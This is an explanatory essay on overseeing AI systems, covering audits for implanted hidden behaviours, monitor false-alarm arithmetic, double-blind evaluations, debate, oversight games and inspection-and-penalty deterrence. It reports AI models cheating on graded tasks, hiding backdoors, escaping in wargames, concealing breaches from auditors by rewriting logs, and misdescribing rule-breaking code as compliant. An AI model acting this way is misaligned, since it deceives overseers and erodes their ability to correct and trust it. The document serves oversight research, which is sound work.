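A researcher with access to a model's weights can examine the numbers the model computes as it works. In principle, these could show that the council's system had settled on 51 per cent before it reported 54, which neither the report nor a record of its queries would reveal. Some companies already use simple tools called probes, which look for a particular pattern in these numbers. Taylor and colleagues think the more advanced tools are promising but not yet mature enough to replace other evidence.

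The best test of such tools so far is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. They made four models per behaviour by combining two methods of implanting it with two methods of training the model not to admit it. Before that second stage of training, models admitted their behaviour in about 9 per cent of cases with one implanting method and 51 per cent with the other. The more effective method of training them not to admit it reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 per cent.

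An AI agent then investigated every model with 13 sets of tools, 16 times with each set. It logged its observations and ended each investigation with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in about 37 per cent of investigations. The two best sets of tools raised this above 50 per cent. Both gave the agent all the replies to a wide variety of prompts written by another model, and neither used the investigated model's internal activity.

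One hidden behaviour shows why variety helps. A model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers enthusiastically and treated everyone else normally, so an investigator who never mentioned Anthropic saw nothing odd. The agent found the behaviour by having the model write messages as if it were a user. Some were written as if by Anthropic researchers, and when the agent sent these back, the model responded with praise. The council's system could similarly skew its figures for only one councillor, and a test that never used that councillor's name would miss it.

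Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped in some cases. The best one, which answers questions about that activity in plain language, beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the models that were easiest to audit. It raised the success rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent, but its answers on other behaviours were often too vague to use.

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and checked whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the agent's investigations. The agent would use a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. Some tools produced signs of misbehaviour that wasn't there, and the agent followed these false leads. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as incidental. Anyone buying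 an audit should therefore ask how often the auditor reaches the right conclusion with a tool, rather than how accurate the tool is.

Even the 50 per cent figure overstates the agent's practical usefulness, because an auditor who gave the council ten suspicions, one of them perhaps correct, would leave it with most of the work still to do. However, researchers implanted these behaviours and trained the models to deny them, so the results may not carry over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Taylor thinks hidden behaviours are much harder to find when the model is unaware of them.

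Further training may make internal evidence less reliable, because a probe built for an earlier version of a model may stop working if the model's concepts change. Taylor therefore recommends measuring such changes. The experts in *Loss of Oversight* disagree about how far models will come to use concepts that people don't share. The council has a simpler problem, which is that its supplier holds the weights and can refuse to let anyone examine them.

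### Training history

Training history includes the data, the tasks and rewards, and the checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of the model. It can help an auditor work out what kinds of breach to look for, but it can't show whether the council's system overspent in March.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many of them badly made or impossible to complete honestly. The model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When Anthropic told the model its work would be graded and made the grader visible, the model did things it otherwise refused to do. An auditor who knew about the flawed tasks would have thought to test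 for this, but one who saw only the finished model might not have.

Either researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most, or the answer differs between the models they studied. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to its initial training on text and to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research grew during reinforcement learning. An auditor who looked at only one stage could easily miss the origin of a problem.

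Apollo wants outside evaluators to examine whole training runs because a tendency to deceive might appear partway through and no longer be visible by release. MINT Research explains that Apollo proposes three levels of access: to checkpoints, to training data and tasks, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. In a July 2026 study of an OpenAI training run, Apollo tested a scenario in which keeping a promise conflicted with pleasing the grader. A late checkpoint favoured the grader over the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier one. Testing only the final version could not have measured this change, though the result comes from a single scenario.

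Developers seldom give outsiders this access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. Developers' own checks are also incomplete. Anthropic has acknowledged that it found some faulty training tasks only after training on them, and that it has not measured how well its process for finding them works. If a developer discards its checkpoints and training logs, nobody can reconstruct the model's training history later. When a model keeps learning after release, the history that an auditor examined in January may no longer explain its behaviour in June.

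### Why most alerts can be false

Even with good evidence, most of a monitor's alerts can be false if breaches are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, of which 10 are breaches. It detects 99 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of permitted actions. It will flag about 10 breaches and about 1,000 permitted actions, so about one alert in 100 is real.

In general, if b is the share of actions that are breaches, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

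bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When breaches are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Breaches flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

Laboratory tests can hide this problem. If half the actions in a test are breaches, 99.9 per cent of the first monitor's alerts are real, but only because breaches are 50,000 times more common than before.

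At ten minutes each, the first monitor's alerts would take about 168 hours to review. A reviewer who has just dismissed ninety false alarms may well dismiss the next alert without reading it. The monitor in the last row of the table could therefore be the better choice in practice, even though it misses two breaches in ten, because somebody might carefully investigate all 18 of its alerts.

A second check can reduce the number of alerts to review. If another monitor examines the 1,010 alerts, confirms 90 per cent of the real ones and clears 99 per cent of the false ones, about 9 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. But if both monitors flag the same innocent, unusual actions, most of the false alarms will remain.

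Breaches also often come in groups. AISI's July incident, for example, consisted mostly of one sustained effort. The million actions might form 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, with all 10 breaches in one run. A monitor that reports only runs with at least two alerts would then almost certainly report that run, along with about 46 runs without breaches if false alarms are independent. A person could review those 47 runs. If the breaches fell in ten different runs, however, the same rule would catch only about one of them. A single action that could do lasting damage should therefore trigger an alert by itself.

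### Access and secrecy

Outsiders need evidence that companies have reasons to keep secret, and auditors need to keep their test questions secret from the companies. If auditors send the questions to a company's model in the ordinary way, the company can see them and, deliberately or by accident, train later models on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which a company has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights to avoid this problem.

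In August 2026 Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The model ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had seen them before. An earlier trial by Anthropic and AISI had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

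In addition to encryption, the procedure uses a signed identifier, produced by the chip, for the software running in the enclave. Each side checks that this is the software it expects before sending anything confidential, and nothing runs until both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its own code, but in the intended design those parts can use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI could then be confident that the hidden code wasn't copying its questions, without reading that code.

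Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways. Some of Google's code stayed proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict all of it to the agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, so AVERI's assurance that Google could not see the questions still depended partly on Google.

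The enclave also protected only the simplest kind of evidence, the model's answers to questions. AVERI learned nothing from it about the model's training or its conduct as an agent. The public learned even less, because AVERI's report to Google was confidential and nobody published a safety score. A sealed test applies only to the weights loaded for it. Brundage and colleagues note that methods exist for detecting from the outside that a model has changed, but that researchers still need to establish their limits. The council would need a method like these to know that its supplier had provided the model the auditor tested.

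METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, raises the opposite problem. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. They have better grounds for trust than if Anthropic had made the estimate alone, because METR saw the evidence.

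Readers also need to know when a company has removed something. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system but published only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators expect more transparency in future reviews.

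*Auditor in a Box* proposes using an openly available language model as the auditor and running it inside an enclave. The model would read a company's confidential records there and carry out checks whose scope outsiders could verify. The council could then learn whether a supplier's records support a claim without seeing the records. The answer would still depend on the model's judgement, and the AI investigator in *AuditBench* missed many hidden behaviours even with the best tools.

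## Judging a system more capable than its overseers

An overseer with complete records still has to understand them. Suppose the council's system hands over its data, its code and a forty-page explanation of its estimate, but the official in charge cannot follow the statistics. Many researchers hope that oversight can work even then. They argue that checking work is easier than doing it, so a judge can be less capable than the system under review. They also argue that a judge who is still not capable enough can get help from other capable AI systems, for example in finding errors. If both claims stay true as AI improves, oversight can keep pace with it.

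### When checking is easier than doing

You can check a sudoku in a minute even if it took an hour to solve. Computer scientists group such problems in a class called NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. A "no" need not have such a proof. Clause (b) is similarly one-sided, since a single log entry can prove a breach but not compliance.

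A quick check is useful only if the system can't tamper with it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI oversight, gives the example of AI systems that are meant to learn to write working software but instead edit the tests to make them always pass.

Other work cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Suppose the council's system gives extra weight to the answers of young men because few of them reply to surveys. To judge whether the weights are sensible, a reviewer has to follow the reasons for them and may have to redo much of the analysis. This kind of checking can be harder than doing the work itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite research in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even when they could solve the same problems from scratch.

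### Debate

The best-known way to help a weak judge is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or an AI model, picks the winner. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the systems.

Suppose the council's system reports that 1,296 of the 2,400 residents it interviewed support the transport plan, and a second system disputes the count. The judge has no time to read 2,400 interviews, but the first system can state how many supporters it counted in each half of them. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second system picks that half. Repeating this step narrows the dispute to a single interview, which the judge can read, after at most 12 splits.

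Irving and his co-authors proved a much more general result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last small question right. It also assumes that the debaters compete, because two cooperating debaters could lead the judge to any answer.

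When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). In the interview count, the opponent can always recount each half, but it may have no similar way to check a long statistical argument. This problem, known as "obfuscated arguments", arose in debate experiments in 2020 without anyone designing it.

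An earlier fix, doubly-efficient debate, ensures that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. However, the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form a person could judge. For software, that would mean fully documenting how and why every part works.

Prover-estimator debate avoids this by giving the two systems different jobs. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. If the prover has hidden an error where neither system can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator beats a dishonest prover on average, using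 about as much compute as the prover.

The drawback is that the method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 20 independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99 per cent likely, the conclusion is 82 per cent likely, but if each is 95 per cent likely, that falls to 36 per cent. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument still holds when the probabilities change slightly. An early version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

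### How well judges do in experiments

These theorems assume that the judge answers the last question correctly, and only experiments can show how often people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s concerned exploratory research or an existing market. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers designed the study so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

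Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a coin toss would have scored 50 per cent. Panels that used weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI system argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

Weaker AI models gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. This matters because an organisation that took thousands of actions a day and wanted to hold a debate on each would need AI judges for most of them.

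Judges face a further difficulty when they know the AI system's own answer. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. They spent about seven minutes on each question and got 71 per cent right, less than the 75 per cent they would have got by always accepting the model's answer. Reading arguments for both answers first made no overall difference, although it helped when the model was wrong.

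The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Those who received suggestions got 73 per cent right, and those who didn't got 74 per cent. Ten people who did the research with no AI help got 73 per cent.

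The freelancers' confidence in GPT-4's answers grew as they did their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues think this was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have trusted an answer's conclusion more whenever they found that a detail was true. Better suggestions might have helped, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions given were likely to be useful.

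An official who checks the council system's estimate would normally know the estimate, and so would be open to the same bias. The council could instead give an auditor two figures, with the best argument for each, without revealing which one the system reported.

Researchers can score judges only on questions whose answers they know, so there is little evidence of how judges perform on other questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers only subjects where answers can be verified. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models through debate made them less prone to chase high scores without doing the task properly. The paper leaves tasks that can't be checked automatically to future work, though it acknowledges that such oversight methods are most valuable for those tasks.

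### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They model it as a game between a guard and a stronger AI system that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. If the guard's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

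1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They modelled skill at each game as a function of general ability. Below a certain level of general ability, a model can't really play, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line until the player has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern.

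How oversight fares as AI improves depends largely on whose line is steeper. If guards gain more skill from each point of general ability than their opponents do, oversight gets easier when both improve together. The researchers fitted these lines for four games and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first guard:

| Game | What the guard must do | Who gains more from general ability | Success rate |
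|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a working program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who picked a side at random would win half the time in debate, which may partly explain why it looks much safer than the other games. Recchia and colleagues add that the questions did not get harder as the debaters improved, so more capable judges may have done better simply because they knew more of the answers.

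The success rates are extrapolations that assume neither side's skill levels off. In the backdoor games the researchers actually ran, the strongest attackers won little more than half the time, even against the weakest guards. More capable attackers did better mainly because their programs worked more often, not because they hid the harmful part more cleverly.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to checking a mandate, because the attacker slips something unauthorised into work that passes its ordinary tests. Mafia tests whether a player can spot a liar in conversation. In the wargame, a third model determines the outcome from both sides' plans, so a plan may win only because it makes a convincing story. None of the games gave the guard a written mandate, a log of actions or a way to block a step. A guard with these would probably catch many plain breaches that the estimates count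 as missed. But the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, whereas a real one could be spread across many files.

### Chains of overseers

People who expect oversight to keep pace often have a chain in mind. A trusted model checks one that is slightly more capable, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the chain must cover 400 points of general ability, and each of those points adds one point of skill for guards and opponents alike. The overall chance of success then depends on whether guards have an advantage over opponents of equal general ability:

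| Number of checks | Guards have a 400-point advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Splitting the capability gap across a series of checks improves oversight a little if the game favours the guards, and otherwise makes it worse. The estimates for the four games already use the best number of checks for each. Engels and colleagues treat the checks as independent, but a model that passes its check with a hidden fault may overlook the same fault in its successor.

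The risk also accumulates if developers repeat the whole process for each new generation of models. With a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control each time, the chance of having lost control reaches 50 per cent after 69 rounds.

### Becoming more cautious after each breach

A different approach accepts that overseers will sometimes lose and adjusts how cautious the system must be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an AI agent propose several actions at each step and rate how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then score every option. The penalty for an action a is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback a₀:

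Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ(a) is the score overseer i gives action a. A program then chooses the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a), where U(a) is the action's usefulness to the agent and λ sets how much the overseers' concern counts. The overseers don't have to understand the agent's plan or agree on what the agent should do.

Once the outcome is known, the program adjusts λ by adding

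η(ℓ − α).

In this formula, ℓ is 1 if the action was a breach and 0 otherwise, α is the breach rate the principal will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a breach raises λ by 0.285 and a clean step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean steps therefore cancel out one breach, which keeps breaches to about one step in twenty.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average breach rate can't stay above α in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the situations. This holds because a high enough λ always leads to the fallback. The proof requires the fallback to be safe and at least one overseer to score every other action differently from the fallback.

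The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. Ten overseers running a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw a proposed solution and four random files from the project.

| Tolerated rate of hidden flaws | Actual rate | Problems solved |
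|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No restriction | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of flaws close to the target, but it prevented the agent from doing a lot of useful work. With a 5 per cent target, the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the fallback did. But in a text-based adventure game with moral choices, a 15 per cent target cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without lowering the agent's score.

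Someone still has to judge afterwards whether each action was a breach, so the method doesn't entirely avoid the problem of the weak judge. If the council's official recognised only half of all breaches, a 5 per cent target would hold the recognised breaches at 5 per cent and the true rate at about 10 per cent. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that their method suits rare catastrophes poorly, because it becomes more cautious only after a breach.

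### Testing whether people understand the work

People can also lose track of work they are able to understand, because there is too much of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work is too difficult for experts. It quotes an Anthropic employee who realises, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

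The paper proposes examining the people responsible instead of the system. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or software, studies it and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, they have to explain without using AI how it is designed, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. For every important point, at least one of them must know the answer. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole industry understands this poorly.

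If staff cannot show that they understand the work, the company must pause every release that depends on it until they can. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. This gives the company a reason not to produce work faster than its staff can follow.

A modest number of random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

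No leading lab has tried the method yet, so nobody knows whether it would improve understanding. The paper offers some evidence of the problem from public AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors submitted more code, with a median increase of 183 per cent. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, so these figures are only weak evidence that reviewers paid less attention.

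The council could ask its official to explain, without the system's help, how the estimate accounts for people who did not respond, and hold back the figure if the official couldn't. Passing this test would be only weak evidence that the system kept to clause (e), because the official could understand the method completely without knowing that the system had added three points to the result.

### Limiting the capability gap

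If overseers can't keep up with AI systems, developers could limit how capable the systems become relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would cross each capability threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can monitor the system. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

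Altman and Brockman want to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, the basic unit of text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure shortly before. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than limiting computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount.

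Anthropic's chief science officer disagreed with the choice of yardstick. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, takes no account of reinforcement learning. Yet that later stage of training can make a model far more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

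| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. They might get round the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores.

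Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Pretraining loss is therefore somewhat relevant to how easily people can monitor a model. But Anthropic's larger recent models scored better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, although they may have been better at recognising the tests. Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Under this approach, companies would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

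Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against basing a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose that, and the figures don't undermine the case for having a limit. A more basic problem is that perplexity and capability benchmarks measure only the system, while the gap between system and overseer also depends on the overseer's skill at the particular task. Developers could measure this gap more directly by telling an AI system to sabotage experiments and seeing whether their oversight catches it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calls this test "oversight red-teaming". Developers could then tie the limit to how much of the sabotage their overseers caught.

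### What a weaker judge can recognise

An overseer can easily recognise many breaches of a mandate without understanding the system's reasoning, just as a beginner at chess can see that a grandmaster has illegally moved a rook diagonally. The council's official doesn't need to follow the system's statistics to spot a query to the municipal housing register or an order that takes spending above 50,000 euros.

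Debate suits breaches of this kind too. A second AI system could read the whole log and point to one suspicious query, and the official would need to check only that entry. Nobody would have to work out why the council's system made the query.

This advantage disappears when the breach lies in the purpose of an action or in the combined effect of many actions. The questionnaire described earlier, for example, has twenty neutral questions whose order turns people against the transport plan. In a debate, the system could divide the claim "this questionnaire is neutral" into twenty claims, one for each question. The official could correctly accept all twenty and still reach the wrong conclusion. The opposing system would have to argue about the order of the questions, which the official could judge only by understanding how order influences people or by paying for an experiment. Spending also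 builds up over many steps, but the official knows to add up the amounts.

A capable system might also disguise a forbidden act as a permitted one. For example, it could hide residents' personal data in the wording of an ordinary order to a polling firm. The official would know this is forbidden but couldn't see that it had happened. The council can make such breaches harder by allowing only actions that the official understands. For instance, the council could replace free-text orders with a fixed form and have a separate program shuffle the questions for each respondent, so that the system can't choose their order.

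## Inspections and penalties

The council's official will miss some breaches. Catching the others may still be enough for what economists call deterrence, where the system avoids breaches because it expects to lose more from them than it would gain.

### The inspection condition

Suppose a breach is worth b to the system if nobody notices it and costs the system F if somebody does. The council inspects a share q of actions, and an inspection detects a breach with probability d, so a breach comes to light with probability qd. On average, a breach is then worth

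(1 − qd)b − qdF.

The system gains nothing from it if

qd ≥ b / (b + F).

With b = 10 and F = 90, the threshold is 10/100 = 0.1. If inspections detect half of the breaches among the actions inspected, inspecting 20 per cent of actions is just enough. If they detect only 5 per cent, as may happen when the capability gap is large, even inspecting every action is not enough. Raising F to 990 lowers the threshold to 0.01, so inspecting 20 per cent of actions is just enough even at the 5 per cent detection rate.

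In 1968, the economist Gary Becker analysed how the size of a penalty and the chance of being caught together deter crime. Inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough, but penalties for people are limited because people have limited wealth and can refuse a job that carries too much risk. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that these limits need not apply to an AI system, because its provider writes the training objective and can include penalties of any size.

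However, the council doesn't know b or d. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study incentives for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. They assume that an agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. A system could therefore hide its skill at concealment during a trial, and a council that estimated d from its clumsy attempts could put d much too high.

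### The paradox of penalties

The condition treats the inspection rate as fixed, but an auditor who decides each time whether to inspect has less reason to inspect when breaches are rare. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that must spend resources to inspect.

If the auditor always inspected, the solver would behave and the inspections would be wasted effort. If the auditor never inspected, the solver would misbehave and inspecting would start to pay. So neither side can settle on a single choice. In the game's only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent:

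- Share of good behaviour = (C − k) / (C + w)
- Inspection rate = Ω / L

Here C is the auditor's reward for catching misbehaviour, k is the cost of an inspection, and w is the extra cost of inspecting work that turns out to be fine. The solver gains Ω by misbehaving and loses L if the auditor catches it.

Let C = 100, k = 10, w = 0, Ω = 10 and L = 100. The solver misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, and the auditor inspects 10 per cent of its work. If the penalty L rises to 1,000, the inspection rate falls to 1 per cent and the solver still misbehaves 10 per cent of the time, a result called the paradox of penalties. In this model, reducing misbehaviour requires changing the auditor's incentives. For instance, raising the reward for a catch to 1,000 cuts misbehaviour to 1 per cent.

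AI systems that learn gradually may never settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues tried changing the rewards during training. Their solver was a small coding model that could write a program or decline, and their auditor wrote a test meant to expose a fault in the program. The share of problems the solver answered wrongly fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent with changing rewards, but stayed near 60 per cent with fixed rewards. On 400 new problems, the solver trained with changing rewards also gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it declined much more often and solved fewer problems. The researchers trained each version only once, and a wrong program is not a breach of a mandate, so these results are only early evidence that the auditor's rewards matter.

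### Commitment to inspect and punish

The paradox disappears if the overseer fixes an inspection rate in advance and keeps to it. The council could have a program pick 40 of the system's 200 monthly tasks at random for audit, then publish how many the auditor examined. Keeping to the rate is hard because effective deterrence produces clean audits, and after a year of them somebody will propose cutting inspections to save money.

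The council also has to punish the breaches it finds. If it inspects 20 per cent of actions, detects half of the breaches among them and punishes half of those it detects, it punishes 5 per cent of all breaches, which is half the threshold for b = 10 and F = 90. A council that needs the system's figures for next week's vote has an obvious reason to leave a breach unpunished.

Outsiders have some reason to doubt that AI developers would act either. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their internal safeguards. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but none for withdrawing it. Somebody inside each company may have that job, but a threat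 to withdraw a model is more credible when people know who would carry it out.

A penalty written down beforehand is harder to waive. For example, the council could require the official to approve every data query for a month after any confirmed use of an unlisted source.

### Hiding the breach

A system can also respond to inspections by hiding its breaches better. Gans and Holden model an agent that chooses whether to exceed its authority and how hard to try to hide it. The agent might rewrite its command history or route a step through a part of the network with less logging. They prove that stronger auditing deters some agents and leads the rest to conceal more. The chance of catching an agent that still misbehaves can therefore fall as auditing increases.

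For example, suppose that b = 10 and F = 90, as above, and that inspections detect half of all open breaches. The system can also spend 6 to hide a breach, which cuts the detection rate to 5 per cent.

| Inspection rate | Value of an open breach | Value of a hidden breach | System's best choice | Chance that the council catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3.5 | Open breach | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | Hidden breach | 1% |
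| 80% | −30 | 0 | No gain from a breach | – |

Doubling the inspection rate from 10 to 20 per cent would deter a system for which hiding cost more than 10. This system would instead keep committing violations and hide them, and the council would catch it a fifth as often as before. Because the audit reports would show fewer violations, the change would appear to have worked. To deter this system, the council would have to inspect 80 per cent of actions, or keep inspecting 20 per cent and raise F to 390.

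AI agents already conceal misconduct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested coding agents that could pass their tests by breaking the rules they had been given. The researchers kept the record of actions out of the agents' reach, so the agents could hide cheating only in their code and reports. The agents described rule-breaking code as compliant in 22 per cent of the reports and disguised a special case as a general rule in 33 per cent of the solutions, so an auditor who read only the reports would have been misled.

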